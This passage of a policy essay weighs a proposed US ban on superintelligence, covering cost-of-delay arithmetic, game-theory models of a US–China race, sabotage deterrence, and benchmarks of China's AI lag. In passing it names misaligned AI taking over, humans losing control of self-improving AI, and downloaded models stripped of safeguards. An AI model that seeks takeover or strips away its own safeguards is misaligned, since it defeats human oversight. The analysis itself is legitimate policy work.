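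Waiting also carries risks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that still faces danger from its existing AI systems while it pauses. A month's delay lowers the total risk only if that month's research removes more of the later danger than the extra month of exposure adds. Bostrom also warns that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends, and that a short moratorium might become permanent.

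In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That label fits the "swift to harbor" part of the paper's advice better than the "slow to berth" part. On the forum LessWrong, a reader predicted that people would quote the paper as vague support for going faster. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. Opponents of a ban who quote the 97% figure therefore rely on a moral position that Bostrom does not defend as correct.

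### The cost of one year

A simpler calculation avoids most of these assumptions. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Let f be the fraction of those deaths that superintelligence would prevent. A year's delay then costs 60 million × f lives, while lowering the probability of extinction by Δp saves 8.2 billion × Δp lives on average. The two are equal when

Δp = f × 60 million / 8.2 billion, or about 0.73 percentage points × f

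If superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths (f = 0.5), a year's delay would result in 30 million more deaths. To offset them, the delay would have to lower the risk by 0.37 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.63%. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of all deaths, the delay would result in 6 million more deaths, and a reduction of 0.073 points would offset them. If Amodei is even roughly right about what an extra year or two could achieve, a delay of that length is worthwhile for people alive today.

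| What counts | Break-even, f = 0.5 | Break-even, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive | 0.37 points | 0.073 points |
| Their years of life, with 10 more for each person saved | 0.09 points | 0.018 points |
| Lives now, plus a century of births | 0.14 points | 0.028 points |
| All potential future lives, as in "Astronomical Waste" | Less than a ten-millionth of a point | Less than a ten-millionth of a point |

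The second row accounts for the age of the people who die in a given year, most of whom are old. If a cure gave each of them 10 more years, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the break-even figure would fall to a quarter. But if superintelligence gave everyone 1,400 years, extinction would take those years away too, and the figure would return to roughly 0.73 × f. The third row assumes that about 130 million babies continue to be born each year.

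The table omits the benefits of greater wealth, which can be estimated with Jones's utility function. With γ = 2, a year at today's American consumption is worth 6 units, and no amount of wealth can raise that above 7. An American therefore loses at most one unit for each year without unlimited wealth, whereas someone with 40 rich years ahead would lose 280 units to extinction. Including wealth adds at most 0.36 percentage points to the break-even figure for an American, but more for people in poor countries, who would gain much more from extra consumption.

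Long delays are harder to justify, because the deaths accumulate but the risk can only fall to zero. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5% and superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths (f = 0.5). After about 14 years, the lives lost to waiting would outnumber the lives saved, even if the delay had made superintelligence perfectly safe. With f at 0.1, this would take nearly 70 years. Everyone now alive will die eventually, so under a permanent ban a fraction f of them would die who could have been saved. Counting only their lives, such a ban is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is greater than f.

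Counting future generations makes a long delay much easier to defend, but not necessarily a permanent ban. Bostrom's 2003 definition of an existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, and giving up superintelligence for ever might do that. Jones found that caring more about the future can even favour gambling on AI if it lengthens lives, because every later generation benefits. In one of his examples, a planner who counts all generations equally would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan. But that planner must either gamble now or give up the longer lives for ever, and a prohibition that ended when the technology was safe would offer a third option.

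### What tool AI could provide anyway

These calculations usually credit superintelligence with every benefit of advanced AI, but a ban would forgo only the benefits that superintelligence adds to those of the tool AI still allowed. If superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths and tool AI a fifth, f falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the break-even reduction in risk for a year's delay falls from 0.37 to 0.22 percentage points. The models do not help to estimate this difference, because Jones counts anything that raises growth to 10% as "A.I." and Bostrom declines to draw an exact line between AGI and superintelligence.

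Bostrom recognises that the best time to launch superintelligence depends heavily on how far death rates would fall without it. He writes that if other medicine were about to slow ageing by 90%, it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time, when the risk would be minimal. In one of his scenarios with a 50% initial risk, a fall in death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. He doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. But superintelligence would presumably have to test its drugs on patients too, at least at first, so it would probably reduce deaths only slightly in the early years.

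Some narrow AI systems already save lives or plausibly will. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance. The trial supports the case for a ban on superintelligence, because the benefit came from a narrow system. However, finding a tumour earlier does not guarantee a cure, and these results do not show how many deaths the system prevented.

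AI has also improved hurricane forecasting. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's specialised model predicts storms three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead. The extra day can let more people evacuate. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that for much of the 2026 season the model also predicted storms' paths better than the official American forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead.

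Mathematical results from 2026 are better evidence for the opponents of a ban. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem in September. In November, three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The AI was GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI sells to the public. If discoveries increasingly come from general models, a law that allowed only specialised programs would prevent many of them, a far greater loss than better X-ray readers alone.

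However, neither result needed superintelligence. A ban confined to superintelligence would have allowed both, whereas a freeze on general models at their 2023 level would probably have prevented them. The opponents' evidence is therefore strongest against a pause on advanced AI, or against a definition of superintelligence broad enough to cover existing models, as critics say the bill's is. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for AI, because a computer can check a proof in hours. A new drug still has to be tested in people, and more AI agents cannot shorten a study of whether patients survive for five years.

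None of this makes f zero. Ageing may prove too complicated for human scientists, even with excellent tools, and a superintelligent researcher might make discoveries they would miss for a century. But this is a forecast about a machine that no one has built, and it is no stronger than the forecasts of catastrophe that Castro calls speculative.

### Who would share the gains

Jones's and Bostrom's main calculations treat the gains as if everyone received them. But many of the 60 million people who die each year die of things that doctors elsewhere already know how to prevent or treat. Superintelligence would not save these people just by discovering more treatments, because somebody would still have to deliver the treatments and pay for them. If nobody did, f would be lower, and so would the cost of delay.

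In response, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their technologies create, and the rest goes to society. He also argues that comparative advantage, the principle that even the best producer of everything gains by trading with others, guarantees high employment however good machines become. But Nordhaus measured technologies that still needed human workers. Growiec and Prettner expect people to keep their jobs only while they cost less than machines, and they think machines will eventually cost less. Comparative advantage means that people will always have something to trade, but it doesn't guarantee that they will earn enough to live on.

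The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders makes a political version of this complaint, describing the ban as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Yet the poor have the most to gain if the benefits reach them. Jones calculates that people who consume little should accept larger risks for higher living standards. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

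A ban would keep the owners of AI companies from taking most of the gains from superintelligence, but only by denying those gains to everyone. Taxes and public ownership could instead spread the gains more widely, if governments acted before the owners became too powerful to tax.

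## Game-theory models of a race with China

Jones and Bostrom write as if one planner chose how much risk the whole world should run. In practice the United States and China would choose separately, and opponents of a ban think this defeats the case for waiting. They argue that the United States has reason to continue whatever China does, because it can win if China stops and will lose if it stops while China continues. China can reason in the same way, so an American ban would change who builds superintelligence but wouldn't prevent it from being built.

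James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) made this argument briefly in October 2025, writing that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). He cited Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) similarly objects that a US ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks.

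Both objections apply to a ban that binds only Americans. Many supporters of a ban want one that binds other countries too. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, for example, the campaign group ControlAI asks for an international "trust, but verify" regime that would keep every country, including China, from building superintelligence. The disagreement is then about whether China and the United States would have reason to join and obey such a regime.

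### Two games

The argument usually takes the form of a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces this thought experiment to work in the 1950s at RAND, an American research organisation. In it, police question two partners in crime separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept silent. If AI is like this, each country develops superintelligence whatever its rival does, and a promise to stop has no effect unless someone can enforce it.

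In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, and prefers to race only if the other races. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. The outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do, so a government that would prefer mutual restraint may still race because it fears the other will.

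An example with invented payoffs shows how the same rivalry can be either game. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it is worth −10, and mutual restraint is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −100 to each country. If both countries race, they are equally likely to win. The chance of catastrophe is p if either country races.

| Washington | Beijing | Payoff to Washington | p = 5% | p = 20% |
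|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Develops | Restrains | 10(1 − p) − 100p | +4.5 | −12 |
| Restrains | Develops | −10(1 − p) − 100p | −14.5 | −28 |
| Develops | Develops | −100p | −5 | −20 |

At a 5% risk this is a prisoner's dilemma. Developing gives a better result than restraint whether Beijing holds back (+4.5 against 0) or develops (−5 against −14.5). Both countries therefore develop and get −5 each, when they could have had 0 by both holding back. At a 20% risk, developing alone is worth −12, so neither country wants to break a mutual ban. Breaking the ban stops being worthwhile where 10(1 − p) equals 100p, which is at a risk of p = 10/110, or about 9%. Many researchers in Grace's surveys gave a higher figure.

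If the other country races, restraint is still a mistake at a 20% risk, because it yields −28 and racing yields −20. In this example it is a mistake at every level of risk short of certainty, because the danger is the same however many countries race, and the country that stops only gives up its chance of winning. This is the strongest point in favour of AEI's objection, but it depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer made both countries more careless and raised the risk from 20% to more than 28%, Washington would do better to stay out even while Beijing raced.

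Washington would not need to be sure of Beijing either. At a 20% risk, restraint is the better choice if Washington thinks Beijing is more than 40% likely to restrain itself too. That threshold depends heavily on how bad losing the race would be. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. If losing were rated as bad as a catastrophe, at 100, mutual restraint would still be stable at a 20% risk, but Washington would have to be about 79% confident in Beijing's restraint before choosing restraint itself. Fear of Chinese domination is therefore a good reason to reject a mutual ban only if the ban rests on trust rather than on checks by both sides.

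### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues replace the invented example with a more general model. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, but the model is simple enough for anyone to check. Two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- Δ, the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
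- W, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- C, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence to each state, measured against the value of a safe win.
- σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.
- s, the level of safety, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. A racer who wins therefore has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

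If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ. If σ is 0.1 and neither state leads, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

The model then gives two thresholds for C. Here P is the chance that the state making the decision would win if both chose alike. It prefers to pause alongside a rival that pauses if

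C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and it prefers to pause even against a rival that races if

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

For two level states, the formulas give these results:

| Conditions | A mutual pause is stable if C is at least | Pausing against a racer pays if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
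| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 is Trust, an assurance game. Above 8.9 is Safe Harmony, where each state pauses whatever the other does. Anyone who takes C to mean human extinction will probably put it well above 1.6, and perhaps above 8.9, where a country should stop even if its rival doesn't.

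When one state is ahead, the two may choose differently. In a world the paper calls Subversion, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races because that is its best chance to overtake. If the leader would win an even contest 73% of the time, it is willing to join a mutual pause once C reaches 0.4, but the laggard is not until C reaches 2.8. Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the states are evenly matched. By their formulas, however, a mutual pause is harder to keep when one state has a moderate lead, since it requires a C of 2.8 rather than the 1.6 needed at parity. An American lead might therefore make Washington more willing to stop and Beijing less willing.

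The results are less favourable to a permanent ban than to a pause. When both states pause in this model, one of them still reaches superintelligence later, without risk, and collects the prize. The Statement's prohibition would be similar if developers eventually met its conditions. Under a permanent ban, nobody would collect the prize. If such a ban is worth 0 to each state, the threshold in the first row rises from 1.6 to 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A government that hoped to win would need to fear catastrophe considerably more before it accepted a permanent ban.

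The 15% risk is also a judgement, which Roussel and colleagues base largely on Grace's 2023 survey. If the risk is 5% instead, the first threshold rises to 2.9.

A government acts on the cost it perceives, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising. They cite the 30,000 signatures on the 2023 open letter, American polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the safety institutes that followed. Public concern has grown, but their examples of government action date from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office. They also concede that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

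### Whether a race has begun

Changing the payoffs can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) try to show that advocates of racing have the payoffs wrong. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field, which is a higher bar than the usual one. They start from the advocates' view and revise it in three steps, using numbers that only rank the outcomes.

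| View | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning gives less control than they think | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They lower the value of a mutual race because it would increase several fairly independent dangers: misaligned AI taking over, malicious people using obedient AI, a preventive war, a gradual breakdown of institutions, and a slow, unintended transfer of power to machines. Better alignment research would directly address only the first of these. A race would also weaken that research. If AI developed twice as fast, scientists would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaced it, and a test that finds a model unsafe is of little use to a developer under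 too much competitive pressure to stop.

This step makes the race look worse but does not change anyone's decision, because racing is still the better choice whatever the other country does. The decision changes only when the value of racing alone falls. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why the first country to build AGI might not dominate the others. A small lead may not be enough, and a big one is hard to keep when rivals can steal a model or sabotage the data centre that trains it. If AI began improving itself very fast, the leader might pull far ahead but would also be more likely to lose control of the AI, and then no country would dominate.

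These reasons are plausible, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply them only to the winner's payoff. If the winner is less likely to dominate, the loser has less to fear, so the payoff for restraint against a racer ought to be higher than 0, which would have helped their case. The last step is weaker, because it includes the benefits of successful cooperation in the payoff for mutual restraint, and opponents of a ban doubt that cooperation would succeed.

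In all four rows, racing is the best reply to a rival who races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever the country does. They argue that no rival is certain to do so, and that each country's choice affects the other's. In the earlier example, suppose Beijing would definitely match an American race, but American restraint might persuade it to stop. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, Washington should restrain itself if the chance of persuading Beijing is above 29%, even with no agreement in advance.

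They also claimed, in July 2025, that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and companies were giving away many of their best models. They said they would expect none of this in a real race. They warned that a country that raced because it thought its rival was racing could push the rival into racing too.

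In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung repeated the claim. They found none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race and noted that the US government had let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They concluded that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, though they thought American talk of a race might push it into one. Two of the three wrote the earlier paper, so the finding is not independent.

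Even if they are right, the objection to a unilateral ban still holds. A Chinese company working at an ordinary commercial pace, without seeking world domination, could still overtake American companies that had stopped altogether. How soon it did so would depend on the size of the American lead. But the absence of a race does undermine the claim that China would carry on whatever the United States did, since a government not committed to winning may still be open to an agreement.

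Rendall and colleagues offer no formal model but list three ways a race could end badly: the rival wins, the rivalry causes a war, or humans lose control of the AI. War could start because each side handed more military decisions to machines, or because AI is much harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop what looked like harmless research, unless it could see that the rival's AI was already improving itself very quickly.

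Rendall and colleagues also answer the best argument for racing as a route to safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the critical moment to work on alignment. Amodei's plan for pacing relies on a similar idea. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the lead became decisive, and that a government intent on dominance might never choose to use its lead for safety. Congress could require the slowdown by law, so the second objection does not defeat the argument, but a lead alone does not guarantee a slowdown.

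Their own main proposal is for Washington to do safety research and share it with Beijing, as it shared information during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so sharing the research requires no treaty and little trust. However, it can make a ban harder to sustain. If shared research cut the risk in the earlier example from 20% to 8%, a mutual race would be far less dangerous, but developing alone would become worth +1.2, so a mutual ban would no longer be stable without enforcement.

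### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that rivals would accept a voluntary halt or that either would let the other win. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which each country threatens to disable any rival project that seems close to giving its owner overwhelming power. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then turn to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

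The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, which deters a nuclear attack by threatening retaliation. This approach instead threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. The paper's main example of a project worth stopping is full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei's proposed speed limit is also meant to prevent.

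A country that can sabotage its rival's project faces less danger if it stops its own, so it has less reason to race. In the example with a 20% risk, a country that stops while its rival continues gets −28. If it had an 80% chance of disabling the rival's project, and no war followed, its expected payoff would be −5.6, compared with −20 from joining the race.

The effect on the country that wants to race is less clear. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that giving up a project leaves a country about as badly off as having a rival destroy it, so the country may as well try. At a 5% risk, developing alone is worth +4.5, and an 80% chance of sabotage lowers this to +0.9, still better than stopping. The expected payoff turns negative once a failed attempt also brings a loss of slightly more than 1, through wasted data centres or retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence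 would be useful even if it did not stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and might choose less risky methods.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence can buy time but probably not a permanent halt. Sabotage works best while training depends on a few enormous data centres, and better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers manage without them. If the labs learn to keep out spies and hackers, the only threat left will be a missile strike, possibly on a nuclear power and based on faulty intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an uncontrolled race would bring much the same danger, and that fear of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections instead. That is possible, but governments may also respond by hiding their work.

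If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about MAIM, a voluntary moratorium would fail, but so would the plan to beat China by racing ahead, since China could sabotage American projects too.

### Payoffs, beliefs and cheating

A model can produce either game, depending on the inputs researchers choose. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include the profits countries would earn along the way and their beliefs about costs and timing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, found that adding a cumulative existential risk to the model could create conditions for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that the usual reasons for racing are self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage,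 they argue, a race for it invites war, loss of control and a threat to democracy at home, and a state that puts survival first should prefer to cooperate.

Which of these results applies depends on payoffs that nobody has measured. No experiment can show how much a Chinese or American leader fears domination by the other country compared with a small chance of extinction, and the leaders may not know themselves. They also answer to parties, voters and companies whose interests differ from the country's, and a president with four years in office may care more about a visible lead than about a disaster that might come later. The race also has more than two players. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. For now, most of those projects are far from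 the frontier because they can't afford the largest data centres.

The stability of a ban depends as much on the chance of detecting cheating as on the payoffs. AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* cites the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead. But a country that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with its 5% risk of catastrophe, a country caught cheating faces a rival that resumes the race on equal terms. Cheating is worth +4.5 if it stays hidden and −5 if it does not, so a mutual ban becomes stable once the chance of timely detection passes 47%. Good monitoring could therefore sustain an agreement even between governments that think catastrophe is unlikely. The models either assume a chance of detection or leave it out, and it can only be estimated by studying chips, data centres and inspectors.

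Most of these models give both sides the same view of the danger. Suppose one government puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%. Without monitoring, the less worried government will develop whatever the other does. If the more worried one knows this, it will develop too, because a payoff of −20 is better than −28. One government's low estimate is enough to start a race that the other would have avoided. Trump has called an AI takeover a hoax, and a president who believes that has a strong incentive to continue even if Beijing offers to stop, although opponents of a ban usually describe Beijing as the government that would never stop.

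## How far China is behind and what Beijing says it wants

How much China would gain from an American ban depends on how large American developers' lead is, how quickly Chinese developers would catch up if the Americans stopped, and whether China is trying to build superintelligence at all. Researchers have measured the lead many times, but they can only estimate how quickly China would catch up, and they have to infer its intentions from its plans, its spending and the statements of its officials and executives.

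### Measures of the lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index. It found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and gets similar results. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It later tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), on its own servers with problems in mathematics, science, programming and hacking. It scored the model using item response theory, a method from educational testing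 that estimates ability from which problems a model solves and how hard each one is. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that the model, released on 16 June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December. In hacking it matched an Anthropic model released four months earlier in February.

A month later Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3, and some observers concluded that the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the programming of what users see on screen. Ryan Fedasiuk of AEI, the think tank that had warned of handing China an enormous advantage, wrote that China "has caught up in frontier AI" (quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*).

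CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then tested K3's hacking ability and found it well behind that of the best American models, according to their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. The institutes also asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in browser software. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so about 20 times.

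Moonshot announced a stronger version, K3.1 Pro, in October. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists it in fourth place with 55 points. By early December it was 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, according to EconoTimes's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

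Estimates in percentages make the lead look smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top models at 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and between 10% and 15% over the year before, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3% and called it the lowest on record in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a range of three to 12 months, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026).

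| Source | Date | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | The best at each date | 7 months on average |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months; 4 in hacking |
| Caixin Global, on Stanford's index | April 2026 | Top models | 2.7% |
| ChinaTechNews, on Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | Top models | 6% |
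| EconoTimes, on Artificial Analysis's index | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11–12 points |

### Why the measures disagree

Percentages understate the lead because many of the tests have become too easy. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so no future model could open a large gap on that test. CAISI also used a harder test called PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI has never published PortBench, so no company could have trained a model on it. An average of mostly easy tests will show a gap of a few per cent, much smaller than the gap on mostly hard, private ones.

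Developers also choose which results to publish. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two of Anthropic's newer models in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than an older Anthropic model on a test that CAISI had written. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, but beat Fable 5 on only 12. These results could support a claim that K3 was ahead of Anthropic or behind it, depending on which Anthropic model is used for comparison.

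Epoch AI's figures alone can give two different lags. It found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or by 8 points on its index. It also found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. The four-month figure counts back to the date when a closed model had the same score, while the seven-month figure divides the 8-point gap by an average speed. If closed models gained 8 points in only four months, they have recently improved much faster than their average. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the same discrepancy affects estimates of the gap between the countries.

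Public rankings also leave out models that companies hold back. In spring 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. CAISI tested it, and it scored 57% on the browser exploits, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5, which the public could already use, scored 41%, so a ranking of public models would have missed nearly half of the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2. Chinese companies may also hold models back, but they have had less reason to, since they compete largely by giving their models away.

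The most disputed question is how much Chinese developers copy. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, often through fake accounts and proxy networks. The committees want Congress to act against Chinese AI, so they had a motive to emphasise theft. But American labs have made the same complaint, and copying would help explain K3's uneven results, as The Decoder suggests. A model trained this way best learns the skills that the stronger model readily shows in its answers, and American companies try to stop their public models from showing how to break into computers.

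If so, the weakness in hacking did not last. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's September report that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. The committee concludes that one can no longer assume a six-month lag in cybersecurity, but its example implies a lag of about five months, which is only slightly shorter. The bigger change is that anyone can now download a model with this ability and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

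The American lead is largest in computing power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the clusters they tracked, and China about 15%. Those figures are from early 2025 and cover only a fraction of the world's total, and China has since built more of its own chips. Scarcity has also pushed Chinese companies toward cheap, open models built on "good enough" technology, according to DW. For most of 2026, China's lag in capability stayed far smaller than the gap in computing power would suggest. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the lag to as much as nine months.

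### How long a halt could last

Suppose the United States leads by L months and then stops. If Chinese developers advance at a fraction v of the speed at which American labs covered the same ground, they draw level after

H = L / v

months. When v is 1, a halt longer than L forfeits the lead. When v is one half, the lead lasts twice as long.

| American lead | China at full speed (v = 1) | At half speed (v = 0.5) | At a quarter (v = 0.25) |
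|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

If its lead matches Epoch's average, the United States could therefore pause for six months and stay slightly ahead, even if China continued at full speed. A halt of several years would erase that lead unless something slowed Chinese developers to a small fraction of the pre-halt American pace.

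Chip controls could do some of that. Dependence on American results could do more, but only after China had caught up. If the Americans stopped, Chinese labs could keep copying their last models, and might catch up even sooner than the table indicates. After that, they would have nothing to copy. This is a problem for opponents of a ban who also say that China's progress is mostly stolen, because a country that advances by copying the leader cannot easily pass a leader who has stopped. They can reply that Chinese engineers also do original work, especially on efficiency. Both claims are probably true, and nobody has been able to measure v beyond the frontier, because the United States has never stopped.

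A halt could also speed up China's AI progress. American researchers who wanted to carry on might move abroad, and Nvidia would have more chips to sell to other customers.

When American labs would start to lose their lead depends on the proposal. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI, so they would start to lose it at once. Under a ban confined to superintelligence, they could keep improving their models up to the legal limit and would start to lose their lead only when they reached it. If that took three years, diplomats would have three years plus L / v months before a Chinese lab could cross the limit. A country that lost its lead could still resume development and catch up if it had several times as much computing power as the new leader, provided that the new leader's AI had not begun to improve itself rapidly.

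### Whether China is trying to build superintelligence

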